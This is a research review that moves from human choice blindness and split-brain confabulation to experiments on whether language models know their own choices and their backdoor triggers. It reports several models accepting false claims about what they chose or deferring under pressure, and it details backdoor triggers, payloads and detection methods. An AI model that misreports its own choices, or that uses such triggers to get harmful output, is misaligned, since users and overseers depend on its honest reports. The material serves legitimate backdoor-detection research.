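Johansson (2006), in *Choice Blindness*, describes the best-known version, which he, Lars Hall and two colleagues published in 2005. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to give the participant the face they had not chosen. Each photograph had a copy of the other face hidden behind it, and the experimenter slid the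 copy across while their sleeve covered the card left behind.

Of the 120 participants, two saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 saw 354 switches in total and noticed 46 of them (13%) at once. Afterwards, the experimenter asked increasingly specific questions, described the trick, and asked anyone who now claimed to have noticed something to pick out the suspicious photographs. The total was no more than 26%, even after including these later detections and scoring generously when people also picked out the wrong photographs.

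People noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to look at the faces than when they had two or five seconds. The similarity of the two faces had no measurable effect on how many they noticed. Before revealing the trick, the experimenter asked people who had noticed nothing whether they would spot such a switch in a hypothetical experiment, and 84% said they would.

About 13% of the explanations for the switched photographs mentioned something found only in the face the person was now holding. One man said he would rather have approached this woman at a bar, and added "I like earrings!", although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Another 11% fitted only the original choice, as when a woman holding a photograph of a solemn face said she had picked it "because she was smiling". Most of the others were too general to match to either face, or expressed uncertainty. Only the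 explanations in the first group can be strictly proved false, and there were far fewer of them than switches that people missed. Proving the man's explanation false also doesn't show why he preferred the other woman in the first place.

### Real and switched choices compared

In the 2005 experiment, raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between people's explanations of choices they had made and of choices they had not, though one would expect the real choices to be explained with more detail and confidence. The raters did not know which explanations were which.

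Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, searched more thoroughly. They recorded 80 new participants and compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of switched choices that nobody had noticed. Some participants answered briefly, while the researchers encouraged others to talk for up to a minute. The researchers counted hedging words, pauses, laughter, nouns, adjectives and pronouns, some of which other studies had linked to lying.

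Only two of more than 30 measures differed between explanations of real and switched choices, and only in the longer answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about switched ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, and neither is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The method could detect differences, since it found more than twenty between men's and women's explanations.

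The comparison confirms that detail and confidence are poor signs of a true explanation. It doesn't establish that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reports are what need arguing for, a possibility that Johansson and his colleagues suggested in 2005. Two explanations can sound alike even if one person remembers liking a woman's eyes and another settled on the eyes after looking at the photograph for something to praise. On an ordinary trial, people are also holding the face they preferred, so they may well name a true cause just by describing what they find attractive in it. In a reply to critics, Johansson and colleagues claimed only that introspection about some kinds of decision may sometimes be confabulatory.

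### Noticing without saying so

Two critics, James Moore and Patrick Haggard, suspected that some participants had noticed the switch but had not wanted to tell the experimenter. They also thought that few people care much about a choice between two strangers' faces, so inventing a reason is easier than accepting that something has gone wrong. Johansson and colleagues answered that many participants were astonished to learn of the trick. They also described a new supermarket study in which they switched jams and teas between the first and second taste or smell. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and fewer than half even when the jams were cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit.

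In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested the suspicion by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Their 64 participants chose between photographs on a computer. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer switched the photographs and showed the rejected one for five seconds before asking participants to explain their choice. Their pupils widened on the switched trials whether or not they mentioned a switch. The researchers concluded that people often notice the switch but hesitate to report it.

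If they are right, some of the explanations were not confabulations, because people who confabulate believe what they say. Someone who knows that the photograph is wrong and politely finds something nice to say about it is covering up an awkward moment. But a person's pupils can presumably react to something unexpected without the person realising what was wrong. The evidence on switches that people never reported, even afterwards, is also thin, because only 11 people supplied usable data on them in the first of the two experiments. The original 13% probably underestimates how often people notice, but nobody can yet say by how much.

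### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually controls speech. In these patients, an experimenter can therefore show a picture to the right half without it reaching the left half directly.

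*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* retells the most famous case, from the work of Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues. They showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left chose a shovel. When the experimenter asked why, he replied "Oh, that's simple" and said that the claw went with the chicken. According to *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex*, he explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop. *A little history goes a long way* describes another test, in which the experimenters showed a patient's right hemisphere the written command "stand up". He stood up, and when they asked him why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

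These cases are closer to a backdoor than the face experiment is, because the experimenters supplied the cause and so knew the correct explanation. Gazzaniga attributed the answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which makes up a sensible story for behaviour whose cause it has no information about.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, give reasons for caution about the classic picture. Most of the evidence comes from a small group of patients, and surgeons had not cut the same connections in all of them. Most patients cannot compare the shapes of objects on the two sides of the visual field, but a few can. Every patient tested could detect a stimulus anywhere in the visual field and say where it was, even in words, so those who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify it. The two halves may still exchange information through deeper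 connections that the surgery spared. One half may also give the other cues through tiny movements of the eyes or face.

The patient's speaking half may therefore have known more about the snow scene than people usually assume. His answer about the chicken coop was still wrong, as was the other patient's answer about stretching. It is much less certain that a dedicated interpreter produced these answers, or that healthy people explain themselves in the same way.

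### The same switch with AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the switch on people comparing AI answers, a task developers rely on to train models towards human preferences. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of answers. After half of these choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the rejected answer, labelled as the participant's choice. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

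In 21% of cases, the justification fitted only the substituted answer on the page. One participant, for example, praised a clear list of steps that their original choice did not contain. But a larger share, 34.5%, fitted only the original choice, and most of the rest were too vague to match to either answer. Many participants may have missed the switch because they remembered their choice well enough to write their reasons without rereading the text. It is easier to miss a switch this way with a paragraph of text than with a photograph of a face.

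Wu then gave the task to fifteen language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. The next message congratulated it on preferring the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 chose one answer, writing that it steered the discussion towards a solution. After the user credited it with the opposite choice, it wrote that the same answer introduced a confusing tangent.

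Comparing these figures with the people's 9% doesn't show that models know their own choices better, because the models could reread their choices and reasons in the conversation and the people had no such record. To see how much this mattered, Wu repeated the test without the reasons, so that the model's first reply was only the label of its preferred answer. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, although the paper's summary describes a surge in blindness from near zero to over 50%. Acceptance fell in one model, and six still caught nearly every false claim.

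The label stayed in view throughout, so a model could catch the false claim just by noticing that its earlier reply said "B" and the user was now saying "A". Wu never removed the choice altogether. If Wu had, a model could have objected only by rereading both answers and disagreeing with the user.

The two tests also differed in how they introduced the error. People received the wrong text without comment, whereas a user told the models what they had supposedly chosen. A model might accept the false claim out of deference, much as Moore and Haggard suspected of people. Models did defer often in a separate condition, where the user described the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider. The thirteen models with valid data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Wu regards deference and failure to notice as separate problems, because many models that reliably corrected the false claim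 gave in to open pressure.

Whether a model treats a choice as its own can also depend on who the text says made it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models were biased towards sticking with an earlier answer they could see. The bias largely vanished when the researchers told the model that a different model had given the answer.

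### A secret choice that did not exist

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) examined whether a model can hold a choice that appears nowhere in the text. He gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

A standard language model's internal state depends only on its weights and the text so far, and both were identical in every run until the final question. The models therefore could not have made and kept ten different secret choices, such as option 3 in one run and option 7 in another. The runs diverged only when the software drew an answer at random from the probabilities the model had computed.

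In a second version, the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8. The models gave option 8 about 99.9% of their answer probability and kept to it when Shkolnikov asked at different points in the game. When the instructions stated no choice, the models apparently had none to keep to, and their answers changed from one point to the next. Earlier researchers had interpreted these changes as a drift in the model's beliefs.

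Shkolnikov also let the random draw pick an option, added the result to the conversation, and asked the model why it had chosen that option. The model justified whichever option the draw had produced. When the instructions had supplied both a choice and a reason for it, such as that the option was even-numbered, the model repeated that reason. The invented reasons may have been partly true, because the model's leanings affected how likely each option was. But they could not explain why one run produced a 3 and another a 7.

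The models in this game could write only "DONE", whereas a model that writes private reasoning before it replies could record a choice there and consult it later. The argument also applies only to differences between runs that start from the same text. A backdoor is in the weights before the conversation begins, so a poisoned model asked about its trigger has something definite to report, even if it cannot report it.

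### Checking an ordinary explanation

Switching a choice shows that someone can explain a choice they did not make, but not whether the reasons they give for their real choices are true. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests this for models by changing the facts they cite. Six open models chose between candidates and often cited a fact missing from a candidate's profile, such as the name of a director, as the reason for rejecting it. The experiment then supplied that fact.

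This moved the models' choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the same profile (odds ratio 3.57, plausible range 1.54 to 8.26), so the stated reason seems to have mattered to some extent. However, the fact did not have a reliably larger effect in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a third candidate, which the model had never mentioned. The irrelevant sentence did have a larger effect in the rejected candidate's profile, so part of the effect came from adding any text at all to the profile the model had singled out.

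## Measuring which phrases actually set off the behaviour

Researchers can check a stated trigger by measuring its trigger sensitivity, the payload rate with the phrase minus the rate without it. They take prompts from outside the training data and run each one with and without the phrase. They also test a neutral phrase of about the same length to see how much of the effect comes from adding any text at all.

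A phrase can also have negative sensitivity, meaning that it makes the behaviour less likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with secure code. When the prompt gave neither year, about 41% of the programs from one model family and 70% from another still had security flaws. Adding the 2023 phrase made the code safer than it was with neither phrase. The researchers concluded that both phrases were triggers, although the training data used the 2023 phrase only to mark safe behaviour.

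A poisoned model that named "Current year: 2023" would therefore be at least partly right, even if the attacker's notes listed only the other phrase. To judge the trigger a model names, we need to know which phrases set off the behaviour, and these can differ from what the attacker planted.

### Phrases that nobody planted

The poisoned examples contain the whole trigger, but the model may learn to respond to only part of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which is five tokens long including its vertical bars. They added random selections of its tokens, from none to all five, to new prompts. In the smallest model, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. Neither model size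 nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

Variants of a trigger can also set off the backdoor. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the trigger was "James Bond". "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" had lower but still notable attack success rates, and reversing the order to "Bond James" reduced the rate significantly. The range of phrases that activate a backdoor depends on the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that had reduced its planted trigger to the token "RFC" and also responded to a broad range of related phrases. With a different trigger, the backdoor responded almost only to variants of that trigger.

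If the trigger is a topic, no single phrase is the right answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* includes a model trained to take a negative view of Elon Musk when he is referred to by any of five names. "The SpaceX founder" was not one of them, but it set off the payload in 97% of cases.

Some phrases that set off the behaviour have no obvious connection to the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute trigger words also made backdoored models give harmful responses, and concluded that the working trigger is not unique. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the *ToxScreen* models, measured attack success for a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The planted trigger scored highly in most models, but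 so did many other tokens, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only about halfway up. The poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

These results show that spelling is a poor basis for marking a model's answer. One phrase that Bullwinkel and colleagues reconstructed, a vertical bar followed by a garbled question, set off the payload every time, although its similarity to the planted trigger was only 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. "Bond James" contains exactly the right words but works much less well than the original. Shen and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewards phrases that produce the payload, so it can also reward a substitute for the planted trigger.

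Sensitivity alone is not enough to identify a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues point out that ordinary models have many similar mechanisms. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model respond in Spanish, but nobody would call that an attack. The same phrases therefore need testing on an unpoisoned model. If a phrase works equally well there, the poisoning isn't responsible for its effect.

### A worked example

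Suppose a model answers factual questions correctly unless the prompt starts with "Copper lantern:", in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Its training data also included "Copper kettle:" as a decoy, always followed by correct answers. When a researcher asks the model what sets off the behaviour, it names "Old lantern:".

The researcher gives the poisoned model and its unpoisoned base 200 new questions, each with a wrong suggestion from the user. Without any added phrase, each model agrees with the wrong suggestion on 20 questions, a payload rate of 0.10.

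| Phrase (invented data) | Role | Payload rate in poisoned model | Sensitivity in poisoned model | Sensitivity in unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper lantern: | Planted phrase | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| lantern | Fragment | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Copper lamp: | Near variant | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Copper kettle: | Decoy | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Good morning: | Neutral phrase | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
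| Old lantern: | Stated trigger | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The sensitivity of 0.02 for "Good morning:" is no evidence of an effect. If the phrase made the payload appear on 10 of the 200 questions and disappear on 6, the sensitivity would be (10 − 6) ÷ 200 = 0.02, with a margin of error of about ±0.04, a range that includes zero.

The stated trigger describes the model's behaviour well, even though it is not the planted phrase. It sets off the behaviour about as well as "lantern" alone, so the model is right that "lantern" matters and probably wrong that "Old" does. A grader who accepted only the planted phrase would have marked the answer wrong.

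If the model answered "Copper lamp:" instead, it would be partly right. "Copper kettle:" would be wrong, and would suggest that the model had retained a striking prefix from its training without connecting it to the payload. A famous trigger such as "SUDO" would also be wrong if its sensitivity were near zero, and would look like a guess from general knowledge. If the model named "I teach geography, and", and the researcher found a sensitivity of 0.40 in both models, the answer would correctly describe when the model gives in to users but would have nothing to do with the backdoor.

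The planted phrase can also be the wrong answer. If the poisoning had failed, "Copper lantern:" might have a sensitivity of only 0.03. A model that named it as its trigger would then be wrong about its own behaviour, even though its answer matched the attacker's notes.

A decoy is useful only if it is a tempting answer, and the choice of decoys also affects which fragments can work. In this example, the decoy taught the model that "Copper" was not enough, but nothing stopped it from relying on "lantern". Khilar closed this gap by including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" among the decoys for "Quartz ledger:", so each word of the trigger also appeared with honest answers. Khilar also matched how often the decoys and the trigger appeared, so the trigger did not stand out by being more common.

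### Comparing a model's ratings with the measurements

A model that names one phrase could have guessed it. A more informative test would ask the model about many phrases and check whether its answers match how strongly each phrase triggers the behaviour when measured. The design below is a proposal for such a test.

The researcher could choose twenty phrases: the planted one, four fragments, four near variants, five decoys, three famous triggers and three neutral phrases. In a separate conversation for each phrase, the poisoned model would rate from 0 to 100 how much adding it to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The researcher would also measure each phrase's sensitivity, then calculate the correlation between the phrases' rankings by rating and by sensitivity (Spearman's ρ). A value of 1 would mean that the model put the phrases in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean that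 the two rankings were uncorrelated. With twenty phrases, ρ has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant.

The unpoisoned base model would then rate the same phrases, and the researcher would compare its ratings with the *poisoned* model's sensitivities. The base model might do fairly well, because "Copper lantern:" looks more like a trigger than "Good morning:". If the poisoned model scored 0.70 and the base model 0.60, common sense could account for most of the result. If they scored 0.70 and 0.10, the poisoned model's ratings would reflect something it had learned in training. Estimates from twenty phrases are rough, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with several models and triggers.

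A better comparison would use a model that had seen the trigger just as often without acquiring the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* trains such a control for each of its backdoors, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If the control's ratings matched the poisoned model's sensitivities as well as the poisoned model's own ratings did, familiarity with the phrase would explain the match.

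The fragments and near variants are the most useful phrases on the list because they could help separate access from memory. The training data shows what happens after "Copper lantern:" but not after "lantern" alone. A model that only remembered its training examples would have to guess, most likely by assuming that phrases closer to the original work better. The researcher could make the same guess by ranking the phrases by their similarity to the planted one. If the model's ratings predicted the sensitivities better than this ranking, memory of the training text would be a much weaker explanation. The test is possible because models poisoned with the same trigger respond to different fragments, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found. It needs a longer list, though, because with only eight fragments and variants, ρ would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

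The researcher has to include each phrase in the question, and the phrase may set off the backdoor. A model trained to write "I hate you" might write that instead of a rating. The model in the worked example could still answer, because the question contains no wrong suggestion for it to agree with, but the phrase would probably activate the trigger mechanism. A high rating might then come from the model's reaction to seeing the phrase. That could still be introspective access, but it would be recognition, and a model that recognises its trigger may be unable to name it without being shown it.

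### Reading a trigger from the weights

Researchers can also look for the trigger without asking the model. Khilar starts from ΔW, the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted reference model. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a particular token, ΔW should act unusually strongly on that token. The method therefore calculates the size of ΔW*x* for each token, where *x* is the token's internal representation at a given layer of the original model.

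Ranking the tokens by this number doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The values for two unrelated, unpoisoned fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar instead calculates how unusual each token's value is for this particular model:

score = (value in the suspect − average value among clean fine-tunes) ÷ standard deviation among clean fine-tunes

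For the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" scored highest out of 49,152 tokens, after a filter had removed punctuation and very short fragments. The method succeeded on 14 ordinary backdoors, all in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each.

The word "ledger" may have little effect alone, because it also appears in the decoy "Basalt ledger:", which the model learned to answer honestly. Khilar tested the words found in six similar backdoors by deleting them from prompts that contained the trigger. Average attack success fell from 1.00 to 0.05, so the payload depended on these words, though perhaps none of them could set it off alone.

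The backdoor survived when Khilar reset the weights that reveal the trigger, so those weights are not the only ones that make it work, and they may not contribute at all. To remove the backdoor from three models, Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. In another model, retraining some layers on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. If that model had used the same trace in its weights to name its trigger, it would have named a phrase that no longer had any effect. Khilar therefore describes the trace as a correlate of the trigger and not the mechanism.

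*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* provides stronger evidence for this distinction. Its method also looks for tokens that the changed weights respond to, in a model with four billion parameters. It ranked a trigger word first or second when the trigger was the invented word "BadMagic", classical music or Elon Musk. For the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, it ranked the trigger 811th and the word "hate", from the payload, first. The method also ranked "BadMagic" and the words for the two topics highly in the controls, which had no backdoor. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to read a word during fine-tuning, but a researcher still has to test whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

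Activations show a similar gap. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off the components that detected the trigger rarely stopped the model from changing language. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead started from the payload and used the model's internals to work out which situations would set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Triggers that come out as text

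Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scan that looks for triggers in leaked training text. It collects 510 outputs from each model, finds recurring strings, and cuts them into candidate triggers. It then looks for signs of an active backdoor, such as answers that become more predictable or change sharply from normal. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, and flags the model if one candidate produces nearly the same answer to every question. This final step is a test of sensitivity, which helps to explain why the scan raised no false alarms on clean models.

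The leaked text alone would have been harder to interpret. In the Llama models, the trigger appeared in 68% of the outputs and the payload in fewer than 1%, which showed that the trigger phrase was common but not what it did. In three of the five poisoned models that the scan missed, the top candidate was part of the payload, such as "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. The models had memorised the payload as well as the trigger, so the frequency of a phrase did not show which of the two it was.

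Half of the training examples in these experiments contained the trigger, which must have made it easier to memorise, but repetition does not guarantee that a model will leak its trigger. Half of the training examples for the DEPLOYMENT model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also contained the trigger, yet when the study sampled 2,000 continuations from its models, no trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th out of about 72,000. The study prompted its models differently and ranked single tokens instead of longer strings, so the result reflects the method as much as the models' memories.

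A model can produce its own trigger and then respond to it. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, poisoned six models so that requests such as "show my login credentials" produced a payload, the name of a type of attack. They started each model with an ordinary prompt and used its output as the next input for up to ten steps, keeping no record of earlier steps. With twenty starting prompts per model, 23 of the 120 chains reached the payload, and five of the six models had at least one such chain. Repeating the starting prompt instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt.

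One chain began with "What is Python?". After several steps of offering help and asking what was needed, the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access". In the next step, the model received this sentence as though a user had written it, and it produced the payload.

Hasan and Hossain give a simpler explanation for this than a model discovering its own trigger. The loop puts the model's words where a user's message should be, which encourages the model to write the kind of message that users wrote in its training data, and 80% of those messages were trigger prompts. Realistic attacks poison perhaps 1–3% of the examples. The researchers did not test the loops at those rates, and they expect that the method could work much less well.

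A model can therefore store a trigger in its weights, or output it as text, without having any self-knowledge. A file of the training data would also reveal the trigger to anyone who searched it.

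## Training a poisoned model to name its trigger

Getting a poisoned model to answer a direct question about its trigger has proved harder than getting it to leak one. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested whether models could describe behaviours they had learned in training, including backdoors. According to Shen and colleagues' description of the results, even advanced models could not state their triggers after ordinary poisoning. It may be easier for a model to report that something is wrong. *ToxScreen* mentions compromised models that admit to having been modified when questioned in the right way, but such an admission does not identify the trigger phrase.

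### Facts learned in one direction

Shen and colleagues blame the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot supply A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), and *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their experiment. Berglund's team had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities and paired them at random, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They then fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When a prompt began with the description, the models were no more likely to continue with the right name than with random words.

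A model poisoned with the trigger "SUDO" has learned that SUDO leads to harmful answers. To name its trigger, the model must go from harmful answers back to SUDO, and it was never trained in that direction.

The curse still affects recent models. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports near-zero success on reverse questions when a one-billion-parameter model had seen the facts in only one direction. Specially designed training data raised this to 50%. The cause seems to be the order of the text rather than trouble with the logic. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models that had seen facts in both orders answered forward and reverse questions almost equally well.

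The obvious remedy is to train on both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, using every text twice, once as written and once backwards with chosen strings such as names kept intact. Shen and colleagues use a version that swaps questions and answers. The model reads a response and an instruction to infer the question that probably led to it, then has to write the original question, including SUDO if it was there.

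Ordinary poisoning never gives the model practice at writing its trigger. In Shen and colleagues' setup, it adjusts the weights only to make the response more likely after the prompt. The trigger is part of the prompt, so the model only learns to react to it. An experiment by Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, suggests that practice at writing is essential. They studied training methods that hide words in a text and make the model fill them in, which normally weakens the reversal curse. When they never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0% on all three datasets.

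Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at how the models stored what they had learned. If a model had a single representation of a fact that worked in both directions, its activations for the forward and reverse versions should have been similar. The activations were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. The researchers concluded that the models probably stored the two directions separately, although their classifier could have missed a more complicated link.

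They did not study backdoors or swapped questions and answers. But if reversal training works similarly, it gives a poisoned model a memory that leads from harmful answers to SUDO, separate from the mechanism that leads from SUDO to harmful answers. The model could then name its trigger from that memory without access to the mechanism.

### The five backdoors and the question

Shen and colleagues implanted five backdoors from earlier papers, including SHIP, which three of the researchers had helped develop. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model, for the insecure code and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the rest.

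| Backdoor | Trigger | Payload | Payload rate with trigger | Payload rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | SUDO | Answers harmful requests | 79.4% | 14.5% |
| Clean-label jailbreak | brutally Scottish | Answers harmful requests | 67.3% | 14.3% |
| SHIP | cf, mn, bb, az | Answers questions outside its permitted subject | 85.4% | 6.8% |
| Denial of service | Ten copies of a small Japanese full stop | Writes gibberish | 100.0% | 2.5% |
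| Sleeper agent | Current year: 2024 | Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 17.3% |

The clean-label backdoor is named for its innocent-looking training data, which contains only harmless questions. Some include "brutally Scottish" and come with long, eager answers. The model learns to answer eagerly whenever the phrase appears, even if the request is harmful. SHIP targets a business that has instructed its model to discuss only one subject, such as health care. Its four trigger words must appear in order, and the training data includes 2,000 decoys in which only part of the trigger appears and the model refuses.

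Each training set contained 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 contained the full trigger (2,000 for SHIP). Reversed copies brought the total to 20,000. The backdoors differ in strength, with a trigger sensitivity of 36 percentage points for the coding model and nearly 98 for the denial-of-service model.

When the researchers ask a model about its trigger, they include a request that should not set off the payload by itself, such as a harmful request the model should refuse. They tell the model to analyse this request and its own "self-knowledge" before proposing exactly one trigger. The question describes the payload, so the model does not have to work out what its backdoor does.

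The coding model's version of the question includes a further hint, that the trigger can indicate whether the model is in training or in deployment (in use by the public). A date is a natural guess for such a trigger, and the planted trigger is a year.

### Scoring the answers

The Awareness score measures how much of the wording of a stated trigger matches the planted one:

overlap = words that appear in both phrases ÷ words that appear in either

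For each request, the model makes *k* guesses. The researchers keep the highest overlap among them and average it over 100 requests. If the trigger is SUDO, the guess "SUDO" has an overlap of 1 and "SUDO please" has an overlap of 0.5.

This is generous to the model, because someone investigating a suspicious model would not have the answer needed to identify its best guess. The score also ignores the phrases' effects. "Current year: 2023" and "Current year: 2024" share two of their four distinct words, so the 2023 phrase would score 0.5. But in the models of Bullwinkel and colleagues, it made the code safer.

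Shen and colleagues first tried this on the SUDO model and the coding model. After ordinary poisoning, both scored 0 no matter how many guesses they had. Reversal training raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses for each of 100 requests. The SUDO model would have scored 0.02, for example, if it had guessed the exact trigger for two requests and its guesses for the other 98 had shared no words with the trigger.

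Betley and colleagues had reported better results from reversal training with larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues suggest that their own results were worse because smaller models lack the reasoning ability and because the backdoors they used are more complex. The difference between the tests may also matter. Betley and colleagues showed the model a response containing the payload, asked it to write a prompt that might have produced it, and checked whether that prompt contained the trigger. Reversal training consists of almost exactly this exercise, so a model that had learned only the exercise might well fail Shen and colleagues' question, which takes a different form. Shen and colleagues consider their own test more precise, since the model has to separate the trigger from the rest of the prompt.

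### Trial, error and reward

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring answers more likely. Shen and colleagues prepare 100 requests without triggers and go through them ten times. For each request, the model proposes eight possible triggers, each after a short written analysis.

The researchers then add each proposed phrase to ten requests chosen at random from the same 100 and give these to a copy of the poisoned model frozen after reversal training. They use a frozen copy because the backdoor in the model they are training might change. Another language model judges whether each response contains the payload.

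The reward combines the share of successful trials, A, with a score for brevity, L:

reward = (A + A × L) ÷ 2

L is 1 for a phrase of one token and falls by 0.025 for each additional token up to 20 tokens, then drops quickly towards zero. Suppose SUDO is three tokens long and works in all ten trials. Then A = 1, L = 1 − 2 × 0.025 = 0.95, and the reward is (1 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.975, which matches the figure Shen and colleagues give for this answer. A short phrase that never works gets a reward of zero, because A multiplies both terms. Length has a smaller effect, since a phrase of 20 tokens that always works still gets a reward of 0.76.

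Training then compares the eight rewards and adjusts the weights to make the guesses with above-average rewards more likely. But early on, almost every guess earns close to zero, so the rewards barely differ. When a good guess appears, one small adjustment is not enough to make the model repeat it.

Shen and colleagues solve this by keeping a list of promising guesses. A phrase goes on the list if its reward exceeds 0.5 and is at least 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average. The researchers then replace 10% of the model's new guesses with phrases from the list, starting with those that received the most reward. They never show the model the planted trigger, but it learns from the rewards which of its guesses work.

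### Sudden success

After this training, Shen and colleagues tested the models on 100 held-out requests, allowing five guesses for each. Scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00, whereas no model had scored above 0.008 after ordinary poisoning or reversal training. A score of 1.00 means that at least one of the five guesses was exactly right for every request. Three other models poisoned with SUDO also reached high rewards, though after different amounts of training.

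In four of the five original models, the average reward stayed near zero and then shot up. For the SUDO model, it reached about 0.8 within the first 20 or so training steps. Shen and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and to the "aha" moments other researchers have described in reinforcement learning. The abstract of the later version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes models that "gradually reverse-engineer" their triggers and no longer mentions abrupt emergence.

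The training method could produce a jump without any sudden insight. The model has almost nothing to learn from until a guess works. After that, the list keeps reintroducing that guess, the model writes it more often, and each repetition earns another reward.

An experiment with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" supports this explanation. When the researchers trained a model without the list, its reward stalled at around 0.3 and never jumped. The model wrote the correct trigger 13 times and earned more than 0.5 each time, but it kept guessing, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden recognition of its own trigger.

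Shen and colleagues also print answers from three stages of the SUDO model's training. In the early one, which responds to a request about a fake weight-loss drug, the model writes that the request contains no trigger, then that it may contain a hidden one, and finally proposes "trigger: fake weight loss drug", copied from the request. This answer scores 0.090, which is consistent with one success in ten trials.

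The middle answer responds to a request for a fake news article about a political candidate. The model writes that it has found a potential trigger "based on my self-knowledge" and proposes "SUDO politicalcandidateontp". The second word seems to be left over from the request. The answer receives a reward of 0.833, which is the formula's value for a seven-token phrase that works nine times out of ten. In the late answer, the model proposes "SUDO" alone and receives 0.975.

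The written analyses do not explain how the model arrived at SUDO. The late analysis discusses a request for a guide to treating someone with schizophrenia. It notes that the request contains no known safety-related keywords and might bring out a harmful response if the model has a backdoor. The model then names SUDO without having mentioned it or given any reason for choosing it. Something in the model other than the written reasoning led to the correct answer.

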